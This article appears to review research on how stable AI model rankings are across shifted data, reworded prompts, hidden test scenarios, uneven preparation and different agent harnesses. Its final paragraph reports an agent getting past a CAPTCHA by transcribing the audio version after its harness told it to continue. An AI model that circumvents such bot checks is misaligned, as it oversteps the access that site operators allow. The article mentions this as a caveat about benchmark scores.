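The probit scale inverts $\Phi$, leaving the fraction inside the brackets, which increases linearly with skill. The same is true on any other test, so plotting the classifiers' scaled accuracies on one test against those on another gives a straight line. If harder pictures lower every scaled accuracy by 0.5, a classifier at 84 per cent drops to 69 and one at 69 drops to 50. The gap between them grows from 15 points to 19, much as the gaps grew on the new ImageNet test.

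In this model, no shift can reverse the classifiers' order, because a picture that is harder for one classifier is harder for all of them. Recht and colleagues meant the model as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

The table gives some of Miller and colleagues' results. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. The last column gives the chance that two models picked at random swap places, calculated from the earlier formula with $r$ as the square root of $R^2$.

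| Original data | Shifted data | $R^2$ | Pairs expected to swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Another rebuilt test | 0.997 | 2% |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 2% |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 4% |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 0.881 | 11% |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 | 24% |
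| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with random noise | 0.44 | 27% |

The rates for the rebuilt tests and the satellite images are far lower than the 20 to 33 per cent expected between different benchmarks for recent models. This is partly because Miller and colleagues deliberately included very weak models, some trained on only 1 per cent of the data, and any two rankings agree better when the models vary widely in strength. The order of closely matched models is still less certain. With an $R^2$ of 0.996, a lead of a tenth of a standard deviation disappears about 13 per cent of the time.

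On the wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on wildlife pictures. Even if both lines slope upwards, a model on the higher line can be more accurate on the new data than a model on the lower line that had slightly higher original accuracy. A buyer who compares the two kinds by their original accuracy may therefore pick the wrong model.

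The linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on new data disappeared on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides used to test whether models can detect breast cancer that has spread. The slides come from several hospitals, which stain and scan them differently. In an extreme case of underspecification, models that were right 95 per cent of the time on slides from the original hospitals had accuracies ranging from 95 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than chance, at a new hospital.

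### A line that slopes down

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) used Camelyon17 to test ten copies of one network that differed only in the random numbers used in training. They retrained the last layer of each copy ten times, for between one and ten passes through the data, which produced 1,000 versions. Within nearly every copy, the versions that did slightly better at the original hospitals did worse at the new one. A training method that pushes versions to rely on different features of the slides produced a wider range of accuracies and made the trade-off clearer. In some cases, accuracy rose at both the original and new hospitals up to a point, after which further gains at the original hospitals came with lower accuracy at the new one.

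Such a trade-off can arise when a model relies on a spurious feature, a pattern that helps on the original data but misleads on the shifted data. Suppose slides with tumours happened to be slightly darker at the original hospitals. A model that used darkness as a clue would score higher there, but lower at a hospital where healthy slides were darker.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this trade-off because of the models they chose. When Teney's team plotted only the versions trained for ten passes, with all ten copies on one chart, the downward slopes disappeared. Developers usually keep only the version that scores best on the original data, so comparisons seldom include the versions that would reveal a trade-off.

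Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations, to different extents, in four of the five other datasets they examined, so the pattern is not peculiar to one set of slides, but they say its frequency is hard to estimate. Their comparisons on Camelyon17 are also among versions of a single network, which makes them more relevant to a developer deciding when to stop training than to a buyer choosing between rival products. The trade-off is also not inevitable, since other researchers built extra knowledge of the task into their systems and did better than any of these versions at both the original hospitals and the new one.

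### Searching for the exceptions

The order of the classifiers can also be reversed in part of a dataset even when the line for the whole dataset rises. In this invented example, three classifiers are tested on 100 photographs from a new wildlife camera, 60 taken by day and 40 at night.

| | Original data | Day | Night | All new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 95% | 40% | 73% |
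| Model B | 80% | 80% | 50% | 68% |
| Model C | 70% | 65% | 60% | 63% |

The models rank in the same order on the new photographs overall as on the original data, but in exactly the reverse order on the night shots. In Gause's terms, the new camera's day and night photographs are two niches. C, the worst model on the original test, is the best choice when more than 60 per cent of the photographs are night shots.

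Here the two groups have names. In practice nobody may know what distinguishes the photographs on which better models do worse. Salaudeen, who had shown with Hardt how well rankings can hold, later worked on a way to find such photographs without knowing. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, call the method OODSelect. It works as follows:

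1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the original data, and measure each one's accuracy on original examples held back from training.
2. Run every model on every shifted example, and record a 1 for each correct answer and a 0 for each wrong one.
3. Decide how many shifted examples, $S$, to select, and give each example $j$ a weight $w_j$ between 0 and 1.
4. Compute each model's accuracy on the weighted examples, and the correlation of these accuracies with the original ones across all the models.
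5. Adjust the weights in small steps to push the correlation as low as possible, and keep the examples that end up with high weights.

In symbols, the search minimizes

$$\operatorname{corr}\big(a,\,a'(w)\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j w_j\Big)^2,$$

where $a$ holds the models' accuracies on the original data and $a'(w)$ their accuracies on the weighted examples, both on the probit scale. The second term is a penalty, with strength $\lambda$, that keeps the total weight close to $S$. Without it, the search could settle on a handful of odd examples.

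Salaudeen and colleagues trained about 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to judge whether an image showed anything abnormal, then tested them on 71,433 images from a different hospital system. The correlation between the models' accuracy on the original data and their accuracy on all the new images was 0.86. On a selected 55,000 of the new images (77 per cent), it was −0.60.

That figure is somewhat uncertain. The correlation for 55,000 images is −0.46 in another set of estimates in the same paper, averaged over repeated samples. The negative correlation is much clearer for smaller selections, at −0.83 for 50,000 images and −0.99 for 30,000. For 60,000 images, the correlation is close to zero.

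The size of the reversed part varied widely between datasets. Salaudeen and colleagues counted a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. The table shows the largest selection that met this standard for each dataset, with Spearman's rho for comparison.

| Shifted data | Examples selected | Share of the data | Correlation of accuracies | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
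| Online comments, toxic or not | 25,000 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS, photographs of objects | 800 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife cameras | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS, sketches of objects | 250 | 6% | −0.30 | +0.35 |

In PACS, where the models had trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons, the search found a reversed trend only in a small set of sketches. The models' ranks still agreed somewhat on those sketches, as they did on the 60,000 slides from hospital 5. A few models with extreme scores can make an ordinary correlation negative even when most of the others keep their order. Salaudeen and colleagues write that their conclusions are the same with rank correlations. That is accurate for the X-rays and the comments but overstates the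 results for the sketches and the 60,000 slides. A smaller selection of 15,000 slides from hospital 5 does reverse the ranks, with a rho of −0.71.

### A result chosen in advance

The obvious objection is that Salaudeen and colleagues picked the examples to get a negative correlation. With enough examples to choose from, anyone could assemble a set that the better classifiers mostly get wrong.

The researchers selected the examples using 60 per cent of the models, chose the search settings using another 20 per cent, and measured the final correlations on the remaining 20 per cent. The correlation stayed negative in this last group, whereas it would have returned to its usual level if the selection had merely exploited lucky guesses by particular models. The result also held, though more weakly, when the models used for selection and for testing came from different families of architecture.

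Random selections of the same size behaved like the full data, with a correlation of about 0.84 for 55,000 X-rays, so shrinking the test doesn't cause the reversal. The search also did more than collect the hardest images. When Salaudeen and colleagues selected the examples that the most models got wrong, the correlation was usually near zero, because nearly all the models, strong or weak, fail on such examples. For 10,000 X-rays it was −0.37, compared with −0.99 for OODSelect.

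These checks test the selection on new models but not on new images. To use the result, a hospital would have to recognize the troublesome X-rays when they arrive, and there is little evidence that it could. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs or with an enlarged central chest. But one label for these lung-lining conditions applied to 68 per cent of the selected images and 61 per cent of all the images, a difference too small to sort patients by. The researchers also had other AI models describe what set the selected photographs apart in three of the datasets, but the descriptions were inconsistent.

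### From a negative correlation to the worst model

The MIT article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, making a stronger claim, that the model with the best average performance "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". These percentages match the smallest and largest selections that met the −0.3 standard.

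A negative correlation describes the trend across all the models and doesn't determine where the best one ends up. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on the original data and 3, 5, 4, 1, 2 on the selected examples. Spearman's rho is −0.6, yet the original leader comes third. At the rho of −0.32 for the 55,000 X-rays, the swap formula implies that about 61 per cent of pairs are in the opposite order, against 50 per cent by chance. The original ranking is therefore a poor guide to how models rank on those images, but reversing it would be only slightly better than guessing.

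The correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy differs between models. The selected X-rays outnumber the remaining 16,433 by more than three to one, yet better models still did better on all the images together. Ignoring the probit scale, this means that for every point stronger models lose on the selected images, they must gain more than 3.3 points on the rest. A hospital that needs one model for all its patients should therefore still prefer one near the top of the original ranking. The reversal matters to a clinic whose patients mostly resemble the selected ones, and to those patients themselves, because a model's accuracy on other people's X-rays doesn't help them.

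Salaudeen and colleagues also tested models that handle both images and text and had not been trained specifically for these tasks. Across these models, accuracy on the original data and on the selected examples rose together, with correlations from 0.62 for VLCS to 0.94 for the X-rays and 1.00 for Camelyon17. The researchers warn against taking this as a sign of robustness. The models had not been trained specifically on either set of images, so going from one set to the other may not have been a shift for them. And because many of the datasets are public, the models may already have been trained on all of the images.

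## Language models retested on reworded and held-back questions

Language models are even more likely than image classifiers to have been trained on the test data. Developers train them on text from the web, where many benchmark questions are public, so the training data may include a question in the exact words of the test. A simple check is to reword the questions.

### The same questions in other words

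In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each question, kept the answer options the same, and gave all six versions to every model. On 15 to 30 per cent of the questions, the average model gave at least two different answers across the six versions. Most scores also fell. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models did worse on the paraphrases, five did about the same and one did better.

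The models' ranking barely changed when Lunardi and colleagues varied the wording of benchmark questions. They built 1,000 mixed versions of each benchmark, picking one wording at random for every question, and ranked the models by their median scores. Kendall's tau with the original ranking was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so fewer than about 5 per cent of model pairs swapped order. A model can change many of its answers and still keep its rank, because over thousands of questions many of the newly right answers are offset by newly wrong ones.

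Two features of the study make a stable order more likely. The models' average accuracy ranged from 24 per cent, no better than guessing among four options, to 87 per cent, so most pairs of models were far apart. Taking the median of 1,000 mixtures also smooths out the effect of any single wording, whereas a person at work usually types a request only one way. The models were mostly small open ones from 2022 to 2024.

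*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 newer models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It separately measured the effects of replacing words with synonyms and of keeping the words but changing the grammar, for example by moving the object of a sentence to the front. Besides MMLU, it used SQuAD, where models find answers to questions in a passage, and AMEGA, a set of open questions about medical cases whose answers another AI model marks against a list of criteria.

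| | Average fall, synonyms | Average fall, grammar | Tau, synonyms | Tau, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (15,858 questions) | 7.7 points | 1.6 points | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (1,000 questions) | 3.4 points | 2.7 points | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (135 questions) | 1.3 out of 50 | 0.5 out of 50 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Scores fell most on MMLU, but the order of the models barely changed. Part of the fall may have come from rewording that damaged the questions. In one published example, the answer "Hierarchy of needs", the name of a psychological theory, became "Ladder of necessities", which could also confuse a person who knew the theory. Damage that makes a question equally hard for every model does not affect how the models compare. MMLU also has far more questions than the other two tests, so its ranking depends less on luck.

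Only about 16 of the 253 pairs of models changed order (a tau of 0.87 across 23 models), although Kostić and colleagues call rankings on complex tasks brittle. Some of the largest moves were among models that had nearly tied. GPT-4.1-Nano fell from 8th to 12th place on SQuAD after the synonym substitutions, but the models in those five places had started within 0.4 points of each other on the measure that gives partial credit for similar answers.

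Rankings near the top look less stable. On MMLU, GPT-OSS-120b led Gemini 2.5 Flash by 1.2 points with the original wording but by only 0.3 with synonyms substituted. On AMEGA, GPT-5-mini led Gemini 2.5 Flash by 1.5 points before the substitution and trailed it by 0.5 afterward. The reversal could be real, but AMEGA has only 20 medical cases, so a half-point difference could easily be luck.

Users also differ in how they phrase their instructions. In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had 15 models summarize 850 European Union legal documents under three prompts. One was a short generic instruction, one also described the model's role and the context, and one asked for a summary in four specified sections. Tau between the rankings from any two prompts averaged 0.62 for single measures of quality and 0.68 for the combined score, so 16 to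 19 per cent of model pairs swapped order. On the combined score, at least one model moved seven places out of 15.

The large changes in rank were mostly in the middle of the ranking, where a score change of 0.01 or 0.02 could move a model past several others. The best and worst groups stayed apart under all three prompts. A typical model's score varied by 0.034 between prompts, compared with a gap of 0.242 between the best model and the worst.

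More detailed instructions don't seem to favour particular models consistently. If they did, the rankings from the least and most detailed prompts should have differed most, but these two agreed most closely, with a tau of 0.77. The rankings from the middle and most detailed prompts agreed least, with a tau of 0.58. Fifteen models are too few to tell whether the description of the model's role suited some models better than others or the difference was due to chance.

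*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranks 13 models by how often they gave unsafe answers under different tests and scoring methods, and it also reports the most movement in the middle of the ranking. Crowding may not be the only reason, since specialized models may do better on some safety tests than on others. The three models whose ranks varied most had all received extra training for finance or medicine, and one of them ranged over nine places.

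### A different task

Buyers usually change the task as well as the wording. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ranked 23 models on four common-sense benchmarks, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and then on eight tasks that should draw on the same ability. These include working out what a person with outdated information believes, recognizing sarcasm, understanding an indirect request, and judging whether a series of physical events is possible.

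Between a benchmark and a task, the models moved about six places on average when scored by accuracy, and between 6.4 and 7.3 places on a measure that gives each type of answer equal weight. If the second ranking of $n$ models were completely random, the average move would be

$$\frac{n^2-1}{3n},$$

which is 7.7 places for 23 models. The benchmark rankings were therefore only a little better than a shuffled list. The average rank correlations for accuracy, from 0.25 to 0.38, imply that roughly 40 per cent of pairs swapped, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The top three models on a benchmark and the top three on a task typically had no more than one model in common.

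The correlations behind these averages varied widely between tasks. WinoGrande's ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking on false beliefs, but some correlations were negative for tasks that depend on what a speaker implies. A benchmark's subject didn't reliably indicate where its ranking would hold, because benchmarks overall predicted rankings on tasks in their own area no better than on tasks in other areas.

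The 23 models date from 2022 to 2024 and have between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Nine had no training in following instructions. Rankings normally agree better when the models vary this much, so the weak agreement is striking. But some tasks had very few questions, including two with 60 and 64 and one with 31, where luck alone could typically shift a model's score by about 9 points.

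The eight tasks are also research tests, although Gevers and Daelemans treat them as stand-ins for practical uses. They scored each model by the probability it gave to each possible answer, without letting it write or reason first. The study is good evidence that a general label such as "common sense" can mislead a buyer, but it doesn't show much about how often current models' rankings would change in workplace use.

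Gevers and Daelemans also checked four repaired benchmarks, whose developers had removed or rewritten faulty questions. Three mostly kept the original order of models. The fourth, WinoWhat, is a paraphrase of WinoGrande, and its ranking had a correlation of only 0.35 with the ranking on false beliefs. Rewording can therefore sometimes change the order considerably, and WinoWhat's new order was a worse guide than the old one.

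### Scenarios held back from the contestants

Some evaluators keep part of their test private so that developers can't train on it. Dalerci and colleagues ranked 39 models on public data alone and then on public and private data together. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.91 for summaries and 0.88 for answering questions, but four of the top ten models for answering questions were different. Some of the agreement arises because both rankings include the public data.

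*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest for AI agents that maintain industrial equipment. In the planning part, teams improved the prompts that tell an agent how to divide up a job. In the execution part, they improved the software that carries out a fixed plan. 149 teams registered, but only 24 identifiable teams scored above zero, and only 11 had scores in both parts. Teams could submit repeatedly to a public test of 11 scenarios. The organizers then ran each team's best public entry on 11 hidden scenarios involving types of equipment that the public test had not covered.

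Every team used the same language model, Llama 3 70B, so the contest ranked the teams' prompts and software rather than models. The results are still evidence about whether a public ranking predicts a hidden one.

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Different public scores | 8 | 5 |
| Average public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
| Average hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Spearman's rho, public and hidden | 0.69 | −0.13 |

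In planning, scores fell by 11 points but the ranking partly held. In execution, the average score hardly changed, but the public ranking did not predict the hidden one. The public leader in execution fell from 73 per cent to 45, equivalent to going from 8 scenarios out of 11 to 5, while two teams rose from 5 to 7. The execution results were the opposite of those on the rebuilt ImageNet test, where accuracy fell sharply and the ranking held.

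Thirteen teams are too few to show that the order really disappeared. A rank correlation in a sample that small has to reach about 0.56 to differ clearly from zero, and if the true correlation were 0.4, the sample would still give a negative figure about one time in ten. But the interval of about −0.64 to 0.45 makes very close agreement between the public and hidden scores unlikely.

The small number of scenarios is just as serious a problem as the small number of teams. Suppose the teams' true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. On 11 scenarios, luck adds an error of about 15 points to each score. Even if every team were exactly as good on the hidden scenarios as on the public ones, the expected correlation between its two scores would be only

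$$\frac{10^2}{10^2+15^2} \approx 0.31.$$

One would therefore expect a weak correlation between two such short tests when teams are closely matched, whether or not conditions change. The 0.69 correlation for planning is better evidence because it is high enough to show that the public test measured something that carried over.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* treats the execution result as "suggestive only" but also counts it as partial support for the claim that rankings don't transfer. The paper proposes ranking agents by a formula that rewards a high average score and penalizes a rank that varies between sets of new scenarios. It does not yet fit the formula's weights or test whether the formula predicts performance better than the average score alone. Because these tests are so short, the formula could penalize an agent mainly for bad luck.

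### The luck of the leader

Each team in the contest entered the hidden test with its best public result, which was probably better than its typical result because the highest of several noisy scores usually reflects good luck as well as skill. Economists call the resulting overestimate the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it.

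Suppose ten models can each solve 75 per cent of all tasks of a certain kind, and an evaluator tests them on 500 such tasks. Luck typically shifts each score by 1.9 points. If the models' luck is independent, the highest of the ten scores will be about 78 on average. On another 500 tasks, the winner should score about 75 and will probably lose first place, although the conditions haven't changed. In practice, models tend to fail on many of the same tasks, so their scores partly rise and fall together and the winner's score is a smaller overestimate.

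Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much luck inflates the winning score on real benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. They drew 268 of these problems at random, allowing repeats, ranked all 173 entries on that sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They repeated this 5,000 times, averaged the differences, and scaled the result down to allow for the smaller samples.

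Two entries tied for first place in February 2026 with 79.2 per cent, and Xu and colleagues estimated that luck accounted for 0.9 points of this. The top score on the benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the rises were smaller than 0.9 points. In the random samples, the two leaders came first 30.5 and 29.0 per cent of the time, and the third-place entry came first 26.4 per cent of the time.

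Across 14 benchmarks, luck added an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 points to the leading model's score. The lowest estimate came from a test with 988 tasks and the highest from one with 50. Halving this effect takes about four times as many tasks.

As a check, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks into random halves, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. The leader's score was off by 2.4 points on average before the correction and by 0.7 after it. Both halves came from the same benchmark, so the 2.4-point error reflects only the random draw of tasks. A full benchmark has twice as many tasks, so the error there should be smaller.

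The method also shows how many models are serious contenders for first place. On SWE-bench Verified, 13 of the 173 entries had overlapping ranges of plausible ranks at the 80 per cent level, and 29 at the 99 per cent level. In a separate analysis of the German benchmark, Dalerci and colleagues compared 39 models on question answering and could not distinguish the best from 15 others.

This correction accounts only for luck in the choice of tasks, not for models that have trained on the test questions, developers who publish only their best results, or models whose answers vary from run to run. Xu and colleagues also point out that their results matter for actual use only as far as the benchmark resembles it. In the planning contest, the winner's curse probably explains some of the 11-point fall, but the hidden scenarios may also have been harder, and the average scores don't show how much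 each contributed.

### Unequal preparation

A model can also lead a benchmark because its developer prepared it better for that kind of test. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt compares such a model to a weaker student who has crammed for an exam. A developer can train a model on many similar questions without including any from the test itself, so a search for leaked questions would not reveal this advantage. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that these differences in preparation may explain why one family of models seems better than another. Lerner similarly suspected that the founders of Park's seemingly identical beetle cultures differed before the competition began.

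Suppose model A has trained on thousands of exam questions and scores 80 on an exam benchmark, while model B has not and scores 76. An evaluator then trains both on the same set of practice questions. A's earlier training covered most of this material, so it rises only to 82, while B rises to 86. On a second benchmark, for which neither model had trained, B was ahead from the start. The two benchmarks ranked the released models differently, but they give the same ranking once both models have had the same practice.

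In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first training every model on the same practice data for each benchmark. This training raised the average Kendall's tau between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76. The share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in opposite orders therefore fell from 24 to 12 per cent on average, so unequal preparation could account for about half of the disagreement. Rankings also agreed much better after the training within single families of models, so the improvement doesn't come only from differences between developers.

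After the training, the table of scores was close to rank one, meaning that one number for each model, multiplied by one number for each benchmark, reproduces nearly all the scores. If the match were exact and all the numbers were positive, the models would rank in the same order on every benchmark, because a model with a larger number would score higher everywhere. Tau was 0.76, so the small remaining differences were still enough to reorder many models.

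*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that needs no separate practice set. Each model trains on one example from the benchmark, then practises on the remaining questions by reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers over others. This also made the rankings on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, more similar. But each model is scored on the same questions it practised on, so the score measures what it can reach with that practice, and it could do worse on new questions.

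Agreement between benchmarks after training doesn't show that the new ranking is right for a buyer. A buyer who plans to train a model on the firm's own documents needs to know how good it can become, while one who will use it as sold needs to know how good it is now. Zhang and colleagues accept that ordinary testing is still useful for the second buyer. Preparation for a test is a real advantage if the buyer's work resembles the test, but it makes the score misleading if the work is different. These experiments compared benchmarks only with each other, not with work, so they can't show which case is more common.

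### How weak models can change the winner

Many public rankings combine several tests, which adds another source of instability. Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems compares such a ranking to an election in which each test's ordering of the models counts as a ballot. Adding weak models can change which strong model ranks first, even though nobody has retested the strong ones. In this invented example, models A and B compete for first place, and C and D are much weaker.

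| | Coding | Mathematics | Translation | Average score | Average rank, A and B only | Average rank, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 82 | 80 | 51 | 71 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| Model B | 78 | 74 | 58 | 70 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Model C | 50 | 45 | 55 | 50 | – | 2.67 |
| Model D | 48 | 40 | 53 | 47 | – | 3.67 |

When only A and B are ranked, A has the better average rank because it wins two of the three tests. Adding C and D reverses this. They don't beat either model at coding or mathematics, but both beat A at translation, so A drops from second to fourth on that test and B now has the better average rank. A's one loss counts for more because average rank depends on how many models place between A and B, regardless of how many points separate them.

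This can happen only if some tests rank A above B and others rank B above A. If A beat B on every test, A would rank higher on each one no matter which other models were added. More varied tests produce conflicting rankings more often, which is why Hardt describes a trade-off between covering diverse tasks and having a stable ranking. Such conflicts are common in practice. In *NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition* (2025), the overall winner had the highest score in only one of eight sets of tasks.

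Averaging the scores avoids this problem, since A's average stays at 71 whatever else is added. But the result then depends on the scale and weight of each test. In the industrial contest, one part of the final score was supposed to count for 10 per cent. The organizers left it on a scale from 0 to 1 while the other parts ran from 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect. Correcting the scale would have swapped the top two teams. Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of scales and weights, and the official winner came first in only 44 per cent of them.

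An average can also mix abilities that should be measured separately. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated new harmful requests from records of real AI incidents and ranked 24 models by how well they refused them. This ranking had almost no correlation with the models' average on nine older safety tests (tau −0.016). Seven of those tests measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, and two measured whether its output contains harmful language. When Deniz and colleagues averaged only the seven refusal tests, tau rose to 0.67. The improvement is somewhat less convincing because they separated the tests after seeing the disagreement, though they did so by what each test measures. Most of the apparent collapse in the ranking came from including the two harmful-language tests, and the new questions had a much smaller effect.

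## The same models run inside different agent software

The industrial contest compared different harnesses, the software around a language model, while keeping the model the same. Other researchers run several models on the same tasks in one harness and then in another. These tests come closest to Gause's experiments, in which he grew the same two species in one medium after another.

A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs a harness to open files or run programs. Wang and colleagues, in their study of medical agents, define a harness by three procedures. $C_h$ builds the context, which is everything the model reads at a given step: the instructions, the descriptions of its tools and as much of the earlier work as the harness keeps. $U_h$ carries out the action that the model requests, such as a command, and records the result or error message. $T_h$ ends the run. Until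 then, the harness goes round the same loop:

$$\text{state} \xrightarrow{\;C_h\;} \text{context} \xrightarrow{\;\text{model}\;} \text{action} \xrightarrow{\;U_h\;} \text{new state}.$$

The state is everything the run has built up so far, including its history and files. The model chooses actions only in the middle step.

Harnesses can be very different. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) measured the fixed text that three coding harnesses send to the model at every step. Anthropic's Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens (words or parts of words), OpenCode sends 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent sends 800. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model one tool, a command line, and never shortens the history, so a long run stops when the history no longer fits in the model's context window. The other two provide separate tools for reading and editing files and condense old history automatically.

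### A lead that depended on the harness

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks. They also ran Claude in Claude Code and GPT in OpenAI's Codex, for 66 configurations in all. The hardest tasks came from Terminal-Bench 4, where the model works through a command line and either passes or fails each task. The table shows how many of 63 tasks each pairing solved. DSH stands for DeepSeek Harness.

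| | OpenHands | DSH | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 27 | 20 | 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Claude led GPT by five tasks in OpenHands and trailed it by 19 in PI. With so few tasks, some of this could be luck. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are two models' success rates on $n$ tasks, the standard error of the difference is about

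$$\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}.$$

In OpenHands, the standard error of the gap is 8.9 points, which is more than Claude's lead of 7.9. Two equally good models would differ by at least 7.9 points in over a third of such tests. In PI, GPT's lead of 30.2 points is 3.6 standard errors. The gap changed by 38.1 points between the two harnesses, or 3.1 times the standard error of that change, which is 12.2 points. The true standard errors are probably somewhat smaller because all the configurations ran the same tasks.

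Gail and Simon's test for a crossover requires each model to lead by more than 1.64 standard errors in at least one harness, and Claude's lead in OpenHands is only 0.9 standard errors. The harness very probably changed how the two models compare, but the results on these 63 tasks don't establish that Claude is the better model in OpenHands.

The other two benchmarks help rule out luck. TUA-Bench has 120 general tasks for a computer terminal, and the study used 99 professional tasks from ALE-CLI. The next table gives Claude's score minus GPT's, in points.

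| | OpenHands | openJiuwen | DSH | PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4 | +7.9 | −12.7 | −17.5 | −30.2 |
| TUA-Bench | +4.2 | −1.0 | −5.5 | −7.2 |
| ALE-CLI | −0.7 | −5.4 | −5.5 | −8.2 |

On all three benchmarks, Claude does best relative to GPT in OpenHands, followed by openJiuwen, DSH and PI. If the harness had no effect on the gap between the models, the chance that two further benchmarks would both repeat the first one's order would be 1 in 576. The exact match is partly luck, since openJiuwen and DSH are only a tenth of a point apart on ALE-CLI. Changing the harness does not always change which model wins, as GPT led on ALE-CLI in every harness.

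Much of the Terminal-Bench ranking held. Claude, GPT and GLM solved more tasks than Kimi in all four harnesses, and Kimi solved more than DeepSeek. Ten pairs of models and six pairs of harnesses give 60 comparisons per benchmark, each showing whether two models change order between two harnesses. Leaving out ties, the models changed order in 9 per cent of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, 27 per cent on ALE-CLI and 30 per cent on TUA-Bench. The scores on TUA-Bench were much closer together, with all five models within four points of each other in openJiuwen, so smaller effects or chance could reorder them. On ALE-CLI, Kimi came last in OpenHands and second in openJiuwen.

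A buyer who can also choose the harness should compare the models in their best harnesses. On Terminal-Bench, GPT did best in PI, solving 38 tasks, and Claude did best in OpenHands, solving 36, which is close to a tie. A model's best harness isn't always the one its developer makes. Claude got its highest score in Claude Code on two benchmarks but solved only 31 tasks with it on Terminal-Bench, and GPT never got its highest score in Codex.

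### Why a harness suits one model better than another

To find out why scores changed, Li, Zhou and colleagues compared transcripts of the same model attempting the same Terminal-Bench task in different harnesses. In ten pairs of transcripts, they found 192 moments when something had visibly gone wrong. The model itself began the response in 180 of them, and when it diagnosed the problem or made a targeted fix, it usually succeeded. The harnesses often differed in whether the model received an error message at all.

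PI sets no time limit on commands. If a command hangs, the model receives no further output, and 34 runs on two of the benchmarks ended this way. GPT was at less risk because it set its own time limit on more than half of its commands in PI. In one image-editing task, Kimi set no limit, and its script left the program waiting for input until the 40-minute deadline. Kimi made the same mistake in openJiuwen, but the harness stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported it. Kimi then identified the missing quit instruction in its script, found that the finished picture already existed, and passed.

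OpenHands ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action. This happened in 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi kept sending an edit request without the text to insert. Only one of these runs scored anything. Kimi did not make this error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing. OpenJiuwen also resumed 100 runs in which a reply had hit the length limit, and 48 of those later scored.

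These cases explain GPT's and Kimi's results better than Claude's. Claude fell from 36 tasks to 19, which accounts for most of the 24-task change in the gap. Some losses also had little to do with how well the model fit the software. The connection to Kimi's provider broke during 25 of its 62 Terminal-Bench runs in PI, and the researchers counted those runs as failures.

A higher score isn't always what a buyer wants, either. In one shopping task, GPT encountered a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out, and asked the user to complete it. PI and DSH ended the run there, with a score of zero. OpenJiuwen twice automatically prompted GPT to continue, and GPT then passed the test by transcribing its audio version and received full marks.

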